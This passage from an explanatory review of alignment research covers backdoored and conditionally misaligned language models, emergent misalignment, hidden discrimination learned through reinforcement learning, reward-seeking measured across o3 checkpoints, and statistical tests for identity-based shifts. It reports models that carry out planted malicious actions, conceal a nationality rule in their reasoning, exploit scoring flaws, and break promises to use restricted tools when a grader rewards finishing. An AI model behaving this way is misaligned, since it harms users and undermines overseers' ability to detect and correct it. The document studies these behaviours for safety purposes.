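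Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one of the five models. Training the models to talk like a pirate worked much better, removing it from three and mostly removing it from a fourth, but it also somewhat weakened their other abilities. When the team trained the models to talk normally again, the behaviour came back, so the pirate training had probably only suppressed it. In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in the training on helpful answers and returned later in the same training.

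Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested whether someone can remove a conditional behaviour without knowing its cue. They trained Qwen3-8B agents to carry out a malicious action, such as transferring money or deleting a file, in response to a cue. They then planted a second behaviour with its own cue and trained that one away to see whether the first would disappear too.

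Planting the second behaviour erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the first behaviour survived intact or in a weaker form, or its cue began to cause the second action. Training the second behaviour away removed most of what was left. When the agents learned simply to complete the user's task, the original attack rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Behaviours planted in groups of two to four were more durable, and the first step erased about 36% of them.

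A cleaned model answered normally again, but its activations still carried traces of the original cue. A model can therefore recognise a cue without acting on it, as also happens with evaluation awareness. Some of the cues in this study were ordinary features of a user's message, such as its language or a formal style, so a model can learn to tie a consequential action to such features. But these agents acted on the cue almost every time before the clean-up, so the planted behaviour was far stronger than any shift found in the matched tests with named users.

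### Narrow bad training with broad effects

Planted behaviour can also spread beyond what the model was taught. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

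The effect is real but doesn't appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. Of 12 open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and the largest Qwen3 model became significantly more misaligned in both training runs, and three others did in one. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect, and how quickly good examples reverse it, depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

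Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three proposals: training may strengthen a bad character that the model could already play, the model may respond to the intentions that the data implies, or the effect may come from the training process itself. The first two would help explain why a cue matters, since a model could learn to play the character, or assume the intentions, only in situations that resemble its training.

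### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether common remedies for emergent misalignment remove it or only make it conditional, so that the harmful behaviour learned in training appears only when the prompt contains certain cues. The team asked each model eight open-ended questions, usually 100 times each, and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

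The first remedy was to dilute the bad data with good data. In one experiment, the bad data was fish and seafood recipes with a poisonous ingredient, such as oleander leaves in baked cod. All the other recipes were safe and contained no fish. The team then asked each test question in two versions, one ordinary and one about fish or the sea.

With 20% poisonous recipes in the training mix, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of the questions. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 1.4% when asked to choose historical guests for a seafood dinner, and 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip. None of these questions asked for a recipe. The model also matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, so an ordinary honesty test would not have revealed a problem. The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1, which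 gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

The effect was larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested them with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when given this instruction, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without the instruction, the rate never exceeded 0.4% for GPT-4o or 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even with 90% insecure code. Models trained on only 5% insecure code still showed some misalignment when given the instruction.

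A test that never includes the cue can't detect this. If a share *c* of real requests contains the cue, and the model misbehaves at rate *p*₁ with the cue and *p*₀ without it, the overall rate is

*c* × *p*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *p*₀.

If 1% of requests looked like the coding prompt and GPT-4o never misbehaved on the rest, its overall misbehaviour rate would be 0.22%, or about 2,200 bad answers in a million. A test with *c* = 0 would measure only *p*₀ and show no misbehaviour.

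Telling both GPT models that the user was a professional Python programmer raised misalignment, though less than code-like formats did. After the team trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on bad security advice, asking it to explain things as if to a complete beginner had a similar effect. These results are the closest to a harmful shift triggered by the user's identity, but neither cue is purely about identity, because the first also mentions programming and the second is a request for a certain kind of explanation.

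### What further training leaves behind

The second remedy was to train on good data after the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues trained models only on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 benign examples. After all 10,000, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, and 0.41% of its answers were misaligned with the coding instruction. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

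The remaining rate of 0.41% is very low. It corresponds to about 10 of the 2,400 answers that three trained models gave to eight questions, and those 10 were concentrated on two of the questions. A tester who knew the right cue would still need about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such answer. Ordinary further training removed most of the conditional behaviour but not all of it, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 some remained even after about 43,000 benign examples.

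More realistic training can leave much more conditional misalignment behind. Dubiński and colleagues point to experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, whose models had become misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in their scoring during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. The safety training may have worked mainly in the kind of situation it covered.

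### Explaining the bad behaviour away

The third remedy is inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour seem expected. This is meant to make the model less likely to adopt the behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic has used this method in training Claude.

An instruction added during training can become a cue for the behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. When later questions used that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training reduced this to at most 1% in seven of ten models. When the test prompt included the instruction, the rate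 was close to 100%.

Other instructions also worked as cues, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. The effect varied greatly between training runs. With a different inoculation instruction, only close paraphrases brought the persona back. It would therefore be hard to predict which prompts are risky.

A legitimate reason for the bad behaviour can have the same effect as an inoculation instruction. Earlier work had found no emergent misalignment when users in the training data asked for insecure code for a purpose such as teaching. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this for GPT-4.1 with standard questions, but the model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question resembled those teaching requests. GPT-4o did so 0.3% of the time.

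### The model's own answers and reasoning

In most of these experiments, the models imitated answers they had not written. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts and often reasons before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two differences separately by training models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that explained the wrong answers.

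On-policy training means training a model on its own answers. After on-policy training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the eight test questions 11.6% of the time when the training instruction was present, compared with 21.6% after training on answers from Qwen3-32B. It gave none when the instruction was similar or opposite to the training instruction. On-policy training also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably, but not Qwen3-32B.

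Reasoning reduced the effect too. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 18.4% after training on answers that Qwen3-32B wrote without reasoning. The rate was 3.1% when Qwen reasoned first and the training data included that reasoning, and 6.3% when the data contained the same answers with the reasoning removed. About four-fifths of the reduction therefore occurred without any reasoning text in the data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the format of the answers, which still contained empty reasoning markers, may have had some effect.

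These experiments test only two components of reinforcement learning. They suggest that the high rates from imitation training probably overstate what would happen when companies train a model on its own reasoned attempts.

### Training a model to ignore the cue

If developers know the cue, they can train a model to ignore it. Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with and without a feature that should not matter. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied it to three models trained with inoculation prompting. They collected each model's answers without the inoculation instruction and trained it to give those answers when the instruction was present.

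Misaligned answers fell to near zero on average across the three models and also became less common with paraphrases and indirect versions of the instruction. The remedy therefore works somewhat beyond the exact wording used in training, but developers still need to know roughly what the cue is.

That requirement is easier to meet for identity shifts, because developers can list names, nationalities and occupations but can hardly list every phrase that might bring back a hidden persona. But Gautam and colleagues did not test identity cues. The method also copies whatever the model does without the cue, including faults such as default recommendations that suit White users best.

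### A loan officer that doesn't mention nationality

*Do models say what they learn?* (2025) shows how reinforcement learning can produce a large identity shift that the model never states. Researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to approve or reject invented applications for a $5,000 loan. Each applicant's expenses were close to their income, so the finances could justify either decision. The researchers instructed the model to judge whether the applicant was likely to repay, but rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American.

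The model learned this rule within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applications, its decision followed nationality about 99.5% of the time. It never stated that nationality was a factor. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, almost the same share as before training, and usually only in a summary of the application.

The reasoning contained other justifications. For a 65-year-old Canadian whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, the model called the deficit a minor concern and recommended approval. For an American with otherwise identical details, it called the risk of default relatively high and recommended rejection.

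The team tested whether the bias worked through the reasoning by taking 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality and changing the applicant's nationality while keeping the reasoning fixed. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same, so most of the bias was already in the reasoning. By contrast, most of the effect of famous names on Claude's stated confidence remained when Zhong and colleagues switched reasoning off.

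The scores covered only the format and the decision. Mentioning nationality carried no penalty, so the model had no direct incentive to hide the rule. It may have had no reason to start writing about nationality, since it could earn the reward without doing so. Its earlier chat training may also have discouraged it from openly using nationality to justify a decision.

The researchers call the work preliminary, and it covers only one small model. The scoring also rewarded discrimination without exception, which no lender would openly do. The experiment therefore shows what reinforcement learning can do to an identity shift when the scores favour it, but not how often ordinary scores would. A company could accidentally produce a weaker version of this by training a model on biased past decisions.

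### Beneficial traits can spread and persist

Training can also spread good behaviour. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at OpenAI that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The experiments used invented conversations that put these traits under pressure, for instance by having a user demand a definite medical diagnosis. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. A comparison model received only the usual data, with the same amount of computing power.

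The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 and declined by a statistically significant amount on three. When the team restricted the beneficial-trait data to health conversations, the model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

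The gains came from what the scoring rewarded, not just from the extra conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on the ten evaluations they checked.

The researchers then tried to undo the good behaviour in two ways. One was an instruction to give poor medical guidance, which lowered the comparison model's average score on health and mental-health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144. The model trained on beneficial traits fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336. A helpful medical instruction improved both models by almost the same amount, so the trained model was not simply less responsive to instructions.

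The team also trained models to give bad medical advice. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, a model without any reinforcement learning lost 0.35 points and the model trained on beneficial traits lost 0.31. The difference was much larger outside medicine, on a set of general alignment questions, where the first model lost 0.46 and the second lost 0.07.

The second test doesn't show that the beneficial traits were responsible. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so any long period of such training might have made the existing behaviour harder to change. If so, reinforcement learning could entrench an unwanted shift just as well as a good trait. The test with instructions is stronger evidence because both models had received the same amount of training.

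Dubiński and colleagues showed that a better average score can also hide a problem that appears only in some contexts. A model could be more honest on 44 evaluations and still give a woman a different salary target than a man. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded fairness, but they report no matched tests in which only the user's identity changed.

### From planted behaviour to ordinary identity shifts

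These experiments show that a model can learn a response to a cue and keep it through further training, without mentioning it in its reasoning. They are weaker evidence about the small shifts that already exist, because the researchers usually planted clearly harmful behaviour and used many examples that linked it to the cue. The drop in Claude's confidence with famous AI researchers is mild, and nobody knows which training data caused it.

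A weak shift may be easier to erase because the model has less to unlearn. But it could also persist because nothing in training acts against it. Safety training opposes harmful behaviour, but training may never penalise a model for being 1.4 points less confident with a famous user.

A mild shift is less likely to spread. In emergent misalignment, a model learned to harm users in one way and then harmed them in others. Extra hesitation with a safety researcher involves no harmful act for a model to generalise from. None of these experiments started with a mild shift and found that it became dangerous. The loan experiment suggests a more direct route, in which scoring rewards the identity shift itself.

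The models used in such experiments may also be poor stand-ins for ordinary ones. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues that many existing model organisms behave unnaturally. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that how researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects how easily tools that examine a model's internals can find it, so a tool that works on a planted shift might miss a natural one. Planted behaviour can also vanish for reasons unrelated to a proposed remedy. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li warn that auditors who train a model to reveal its hidden behaviour may accidentally erase it.

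One planted shift did concern the user's identity: researchers had trained a version of Google's Gemma model to make a hidden assumption about the user's gender. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a search for this behaviour in responses to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The shift was clear in the situations its makers had in mind, but even on the 57 WildChat prompts where the assumption seemed most likely to matter, the trained model did not make it systematically more often than the original.

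Natural shifts may also last because new models develop them independently. The drop in confidence with Askell's name appeared in models from several companies. Those companies did not all build on one model that had the shift, so their models can't all have got it from a single source. It probably arose separately each time, perhaps from similar training data. If so, a developer could remove the shift completely from one model and find it again in the next model trained from scratch.

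## Mathematical models of which behaviours grow in training

In the loan experiment, reinforcement learning made a model base nearly every decision on nationality because it was rewarded for doing so. Ordinary training rewards things like working code, and nobody deliberately rewards a model for changing its behaviour based on a user's name. A small shift of this kind could still grow if it correlated with higher scores. The equations for this process resemble those biologists use for the spread of a gene.

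### How a behaviour spreads

In a typical step of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same task and a program scores them. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the average score. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The change applies to every feature of an attempt, including features that did not contribute to its score.

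Let *p* be the share of attempts that show some trait, so that the odds of the trait are *p*/(1 − *p*). Suppose the trait goes with slightly higher scores, enough for each step to raise the natural logarithm of these odds by a constant *s*. After *t* steps,

ln[*p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ)] = ln[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] + *st*.

A trait that starts in 1% of attempts has log-odds of about −4.6. With *s* = 0.01, 500 steps add 5 to the log-odds, bringing them to 0.4 and the trait to about 60% of attempts. With *s* = 0, the trait stays at 1%.

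| Steps | *s* = 0.01 | *s* = 0.001 | *s* = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 250 | 11% | 1.3% | 0.08% |
| 500 | 60% | 1.6% | 0.007% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 2.7% | below 0.001% |

A small test might miss early growth, because after 100 steps even the trait with the largest advantage appears in fewer than 3% of attempts, up from 1%.

The loan experiment shows roughly how large *s* can be when the scores directly reward a shift. After about 150 steps, the model's decisions followed nationality 99.5% of the time. If they did so about half the time at the start, the log-odds rose by 5.3, or roughly 0.035 per step.

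For small *s*, the same growth in terms of *p* is

change in *p* per step ≈ *s* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

This is a simple replicator equation, the standard formula in evolutionary theory for how a type's share changes with its success relative to the average. With *s* = 0.01, a trait at 1% gains about 0.01 percentage points per step, and a trait at 50% gains 0.25 points.

In these models, whether a trait grows depends only on its association with the score. Claude reasoned more often when the user was a famous person in AI. If reasoning improved its scores, any habit that tends to appear in answers with reasoning could also spread, even if the habit was useless.

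*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) uses an evolutionary analysis of this kind to explain why models lose some of their strategies when they train on problems with automatically checkable answers. A strategy becomes more common only if its success is above a threshold set by the competing strategies. A correct method that works on few problems can therefore become less likely when other methods work on more. A trait that helps early in training could lose its advantage in the same way.

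### Why very rare behaviours may hardly grow

Training can only reinforce attempts that the model makes, but a constant *s* assumes that each step moves the log-odds equally far however rarely the trait appears. Geodesic, a research group, studies how a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning affect what it learns. Its *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* accounts for how often each behaviour appears by making the update proportional to the behaviour's advantage multiplied by its current probability.

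If there are only two kinds of attempt, with and without the trait, and their scores differ by a fixed amount, this rule raises the log-odds at each step by

*c* × *p* × (1 − *p*),

where *c* depends on the score difference and the learning rate. Growth is now slow for a rare trait even on the log-odds scale. To compare the two rules, set *c* to 0.04, so that both raise the log-odds by 0.01 per step when the trait is at 50%. The table shows how many steps the trait needs to reach half of all attempts.

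| Starting share | Constant *s* of 0.01 | Growth that depends on how common the trait is |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 220 | 330 |
| 1% | 460 | 2,700 |
| 0.1% | 690 | 25,300 |

With a constant *s*, a trait that starts ten times rarer takes about 230 more steps to reach the same frequency. Under Geodesic's rule, a trait that starts at 0.1% takes about nine times as long as one that starts at 1%. The trait in the first example, which reached 60% after 500 steps, would reach only 1.2% in that time under Geodesic's rule.

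Companies can make up for some of this with longer training. The AI company Reflection generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks of reinforcement learning for its Beam model, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A behaviour that occurred once in a million attempts would appear about a hundred times in a run of that size, though perhaps never in a particular kind of task.

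A rare behaviour can also remain hidden for most of a training run and then take over. Geodesic gives the example of a model that can honestly solve 80% of its tasks but could pass all of them by cheating. If cheating is rare at the start, honest solutions dominate first in the toy model. Cheating still scores higher, so with enough further training it replaces them. A shift that is absent after one training run could therefore appear in a longer one if the scores favour it.

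### Traits that make no difference to the score

The case *s* = 0 is less simple than the first equation suggests, because one style can become more dominant even when both score the same. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, 6% in a cautious style and 4% in a bold one, with equal scores for both. Under Geodesic's rule, the cautious style gets a larger update just because it is more common. By the time the model succeeds in 99% of its attempts, about 91.5% of all attempts are cautious successes and 7.5% are bold ones, so the ratio between the styles has gone from 3:2 to about 12:1.

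Chance can produce a similar result. When the toy model starts with two equally good behaviours at equal rates, whichever happens to come up more often in the first few steps gets reinforced more, so separate runs end with different mixtures. The mixtures vary more between runs when batches are small and the learning rate is high.

A harmless shift could grow this way without being rewarded. But if chance alone sets the direction, this doesn't explain the shifts with named users very well. Independently trained models should then differ in whether a name raises or lowers their confidence, but Askell's name lowered it in nearly all of them. A shared tendency that reinforcement learning enlarged would explain this better, though nobody has checked whether the shift was smaller before reinforcement learning.

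Geodesic warns that its models don't prove that language models behave this way. The toy models have a single task and a few behaviours, each with its own adjustable number, whereas a language model's behaviours share the same weights. The results may depend on that simplification.

### Why varied training could favour general strategies

Companies train models on many kinds of task, and a trick learned in one may be useless in the others. Suppose a trick that works in only one kind of task and a strategy that works in all of them both start at 1% with *s* = 0.01, and the run has 1,000 steps. If every step uses the trick's kind of task, both reach 99.6%. If the steps are divided equally among ten kinds, including the trick's, the trick is reinforced for only 100 steps and reaches 2.7%. The strategy still reaches 99.6% if everything learned in one kind of task carries over to the rest.

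*Physics of RL* applies this idea to reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model predicts what its grader, the process that scores its answers, will reward, and acts on that prediction. In the post's toy model, the language model either reasons about reward or relies on a task-specific skill in each attempt. Reward-seeking can win because it scores better from the start, or because the language model gets better at it faster. Progress also transfers between similar tasks, so adding more kinds of task speeds up learning on all of them.

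In the simulations, greater variety could make up for a low starting rate of reward-seeking, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the task-specific skills. The post had no data from real training runs to test either condition. One reader objected that the toy model leaves out the extra learning a general strategy requires. If a reward-seeking model still needs the specific skill for every task, thinking about reward may add too little to be worth learning.

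A more formal treatment, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, followed on December 3, 2026. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They want to find the pressures that make misaligned traits spread, so that developers can act on the cause. Debate on the subject has so far relied mostly on qualitative arguments, which are hard to compare or test.

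The team tested the framework on language models in more than one reinforcement-learning pipeline. The framework also predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. This agrees with the prediction in *Physics of RL*, but the two predictions are not fully independent, since van der Weij commented on drafts of that earlier post.

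For identity shifts, the prediction depends on how general the habit is. Varied training should discourage a habit tied to one person's name, which is about as narrow as a trait can be, but it might encourage a general habit of working out who is asking and what they want, because that could help with many tasks.

### Reward-seeking across checkpoints of o3

The best test of whether such a trait grows comes from OpenAI's o3. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) from a reinforcement-learning run that trained o3's capabilities and included no safety training.

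Reward-seeking is hard to observe because good behaviour usually earns a good score, so a reward-seeking model gives the same answer as one that aims to help the user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports an exception. When a user asked for a random odd number and stray data in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, a checkpoint from late in training answered 4.

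The team did not rely on such prompts for its measurements, since a model may disbelieve them or recognise a test. Instead, it changed what the model believed by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For each comparison, the team made two copies of a checkpoint. One learned that the grader preferred a feature *f* and that another authority preferred its opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

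gap = (rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f*) − (rate of *f* when the grader prefers the opposite).

The second authority is needed because a helpful model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader wants. For this authority, Højmark and colleagues used the worldwide community of people who code with language models, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should matter little, an invented EU law. The features were matters of coding style with no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks.

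On average across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

The team also tested a moral choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and the task then turned out to require that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

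| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint also broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed little. Most of the gap came from the fall to 9%. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test where the model could falsify a log. Good behaviour that depends so strongly on a belief about the grader might disappear if that belief changed.

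The team checked the method on models whose aims it knew. It trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the gaps always favoured the authority each version was trained to please. Redwood Research had separately trained another version of the model to exploit flaws in its scoring, which raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points.

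The experiment shows growth in one training run but doesn't isolate its cause. The team did not measure how much reward-seeking attempts outscored the others at each step, so we can't calculate *s* or check whether it predicts the growth. The checkpoints also lack the safety training that released models receive.

The model's written reasoning would have been a poor guide to the trend. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two main checkpoints wrote about the grader about equally often, in 30% and 32% of transcripts, though these tests were different from the one with the promise. OpenAI's account of metagaming also found that reasoning about oversight and behaviour can change separately.

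### No growth in OLMo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the same trend in OLMo 3 by applying the method to checkpoints from before and after the model's reinforcement learning, but the tendency to side with the grader did not grow. vigji published the code, training documents and outputs on December 4, 2026.

This was a course project, so it is weaker evidence than the original study, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. OLMo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or too narrow a range of tasks, for reward-seeking to be an advantage. It may also be less able to work out what a grader will reward. Or the invented documents may not have influenced its choices strongly enough for the method to work. Even in the original study, models in some coding tasks seldom mentioned what they had learned from the documents.

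OLMo 3 mentioned possible tests more often after reinforcement learning, as Bharadwaj and Kirk found. Evidently, a model can start to mention tests more often without developing a stronger preference for pleasing the grader.

Comparing the two runs properly would require knowing how much each run's tasks rewarded attention to the grader. If OLMo's tasks gave this behaviour no advantage, the selection equations would predict no growth, and the result would support them. If the advantage was as large as in o3's training, the equations are incomplete.

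### What the equations imply for identity cues

No study has applied these equations to a user's identity, so the implications here are inferred. Common training methods compare attempts at the same prompt, which all have the same user, so the user's name alone can't make one attempt score higher than another. Training can reinforce a particular way of responding when the name is present only if attempts that respond that way score better than other attempts for the same user.

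Suppose some behaviour, such as hedging, is more common with user A than with user B. Let *D* be the difference between its log-odds with the two users. Cue A appears in a share *a* of training steps, where hedging has an advantage *s*(A), and cue B appears in a share *b*, where the advantage is *s*(B). If a fraction *k* of what the model learns with one user transfers to the other, and these effects simply add up as in *Physics of RL*, then

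change in *D* per step = (1 − *k*) × [*a* × *s*(A) − *b* × *s*(B)].

The gap doesn't change if everything the model learns with one user transfers to the other, because training then changes its behaviour equally for both. It also doesn't change if the two products in the bracket are equal. It grows if hedging is rewarded more with A than with B and the model learns to tell the two situations apart.

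Cues as specific as one person's name are probably too rare in training to have much effect. If a name appeared in one task in a thousand and hedging had an advantage of 0.01 in those tasks, with no advantage elsewhere and no transfer, 500 steps would raise the log-odds of hedging by 0.005. If hedging started at 1%, it would reach 1.005%.

Safety researchers test models, and training includes many graders and tests, so a model could encounter situations related to a researcher's name much more often than the name itself. Claude often mentioned a possible test with some users who had a stated job, so a model that had learned to be careful whenever someone seemed to be checking its work might also be careful with a user known for checking models. In that case, the shift with safety researchers could grow along with the model's response to oversight, even if their names never appeared in a scored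 task. The o3 result makes this plausible for models that receive a lot of reinforcement learning, but no one has tested it.

Under the equation, a gap can also open even if cue A never appears in training. If training makes the model hedge less with ordinary users and this change transfers only partly to famous ones, the model will hedge more with famous users than with ordinary ones, even though no one rewarded it for responding to the user's identity. Conditional misalignment may survive safety training for a similar reason.

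Whether training strengthens or weakens a shift caused by demographic cues probably depends on the task. In maths problems and other tasks with a checkable answer, an attempt that goes wrong because of the user's nationality loses points, so *s* is negative and training should shrink the shift. Advice on salaries or personal disputes usually has no answer key, so people or another model score it. If these graders even slightly prefer stereotyped advice, training would strengthen the stereotype. This might partly explain why the matched tests found larger shifts in open-ended questions.

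### Quantities that nobody has measured

To predict how an identity shift will change, researchers would need at least four numbers, which no published study reports together for any model. The first is how often names, occupations and demographic details, or situations that resemble them, occur in reinforcement-learning tasks. For most commercial models, only the developers could count this. The second is the difference in score between attempts that show the shift and attempts that don't, for the same user and task. The third is the amount of transfer between users, and the fourth is the size of the shift before reinforcement learning began.

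The estimate of *s* needs to be precise. Over 500 steps, a trait that starts at 1% reaches 60% if *s* is 0.01 but only 1.6% if *s* is 0.001, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten could make a large effect look negligible. Even an exact value might apply to only part of the training, because companies change the tasks and graders during it.

A simpler question, which Geodesic lists as an open experiment, is whether a harmless quirk, such as calling software bugs goblins, survives reinforcement learning that neither rewards nor penalises it. It is equally unclear whether such a quirk would last in situations that the training never includes. Most responses to a particular person's name probably occur in such situations.

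OpenAI's study of user names in ChatGPT is the closest thing to a measurement for identity, and it suggests that the shift declines in training. Reinforcement learning made harmful gender stereotypes 3 to 12 times rarer. For a behaviour that is already rare, this means the log-odds fell by about 1.1 to 2.5, so the training evidently worked against the shift. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and their training probably relied more on ratings of ordinary conversations than today's does. Without the number of training steps, the fall can't be converted into a value of *s*.

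## Measurements that would tell the outcomes apart

Nobody can yet calculate how an identity shift will develop, so researchers have to measure it. A measurement is useful here only if its result would differ between the possible outcomes. The table shows the expected results for each outcome.

| What researchers change | If the shift persists | If the shift grows | If the shift is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
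| Model version | Same direction and clearly above zero in each new version | Larger in later versions | Effect on decisions inside the margin in every version |
| Stakes | Present at every level | Larger when more depends on the answer | Inside the margin even at the highest stakes |
| Length of the task | Still present at the end | Builds up over many steps | Final results inside the margin |
| Further training | Survives training on other things | Increases from one checkpoint to the next | Inside the margin at every checkpoint |
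| Self-report or action | Actions change as well as words | Actions change more than words | Actions stay inside the margin, whatever the model reports |

These outcomes can overlap. A shift can even grow and remain harmless for a while, until it passes the margin.

For named users, researchers have directly tested only the comparison across versions, and they found no steady trend. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they did little to measure performance in critical tasks, and they leave open whether the effects are larger in long tasks.

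### What significance can and cannot show

In a large enough test, almost any real shift will be statistically significant, even one far too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to distinguish an effect that small from chance.

A result can be non-significant just because the test was too small. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, one model scored 27.6 percentage points higher after a change of wording. The test could reliably detect only effects of at least 34.9 points in that model, so it could neither establish the difference nor rule it out. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) found no significant effect from clarifying ambiguous notes about a user before different models read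 them. It would have needed a sample 10 to 15 times larger to detect the small difference it observed.

### Equivalence testing

Equivalence testing checks whether the whole confidence interval lies inside a margin fixed beforehand, as in the clinic example. It reverses the usual burden of proof, because researchers start by assuming that the shift is too large to accept and need evidence to conclude otherwise.

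For a margin Δ, the standard procedure is two one-sided tests, one against a shift of +Δ or more and one against a shift of −Δ or less. Passing both at the 5% level means that the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies between −Δ and +Δ. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the stricter 95% interval, and a margin based on a practical requirement instead of a round number.

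A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin a test allows. *NOLLI* (2026) compared each model's scores on English and Korean puzzles, with a margin of 10 points. Four of the 12 models showed significant differences between the languages, of up to 4.8 points, but all 12 passed. That margin may suit puzzles, but it would be far too wide for medical triage, where a shift of 4.8 points could send many patients to the wrong place.

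Researchers who choose a margin after seeing the results can make it just wide enough to include them. *PRISM* (2026), a study of changes to models' activations, added a margin of 7 points after its main results were known. All five intervals fell within it, but the paper rightly labels this analysis exploratory.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* avoids the choice by reporting the tightest margin its data support, which for a shift is

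tightest margin = |shift| + 1.645 × standard error.

For the fall in Claude's stated confidence with famous AI people, this gives 1.4 + 1.645 × 0.21 ≈ 1.7 points. The data therefore show that the average shift is real and probably smaller than 1.7 points. Deciding whether 1.7 points would matter still requires judgement. The figure applies only to the group's average self-report, and the fall for Askell was about three times as large.

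### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a model makes the wrong decision for 10% of ordinary users and 11.4% of users with some cue. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level, each group needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.090 + 0.101) / 0.014² ≈ 7,600 independent trials.

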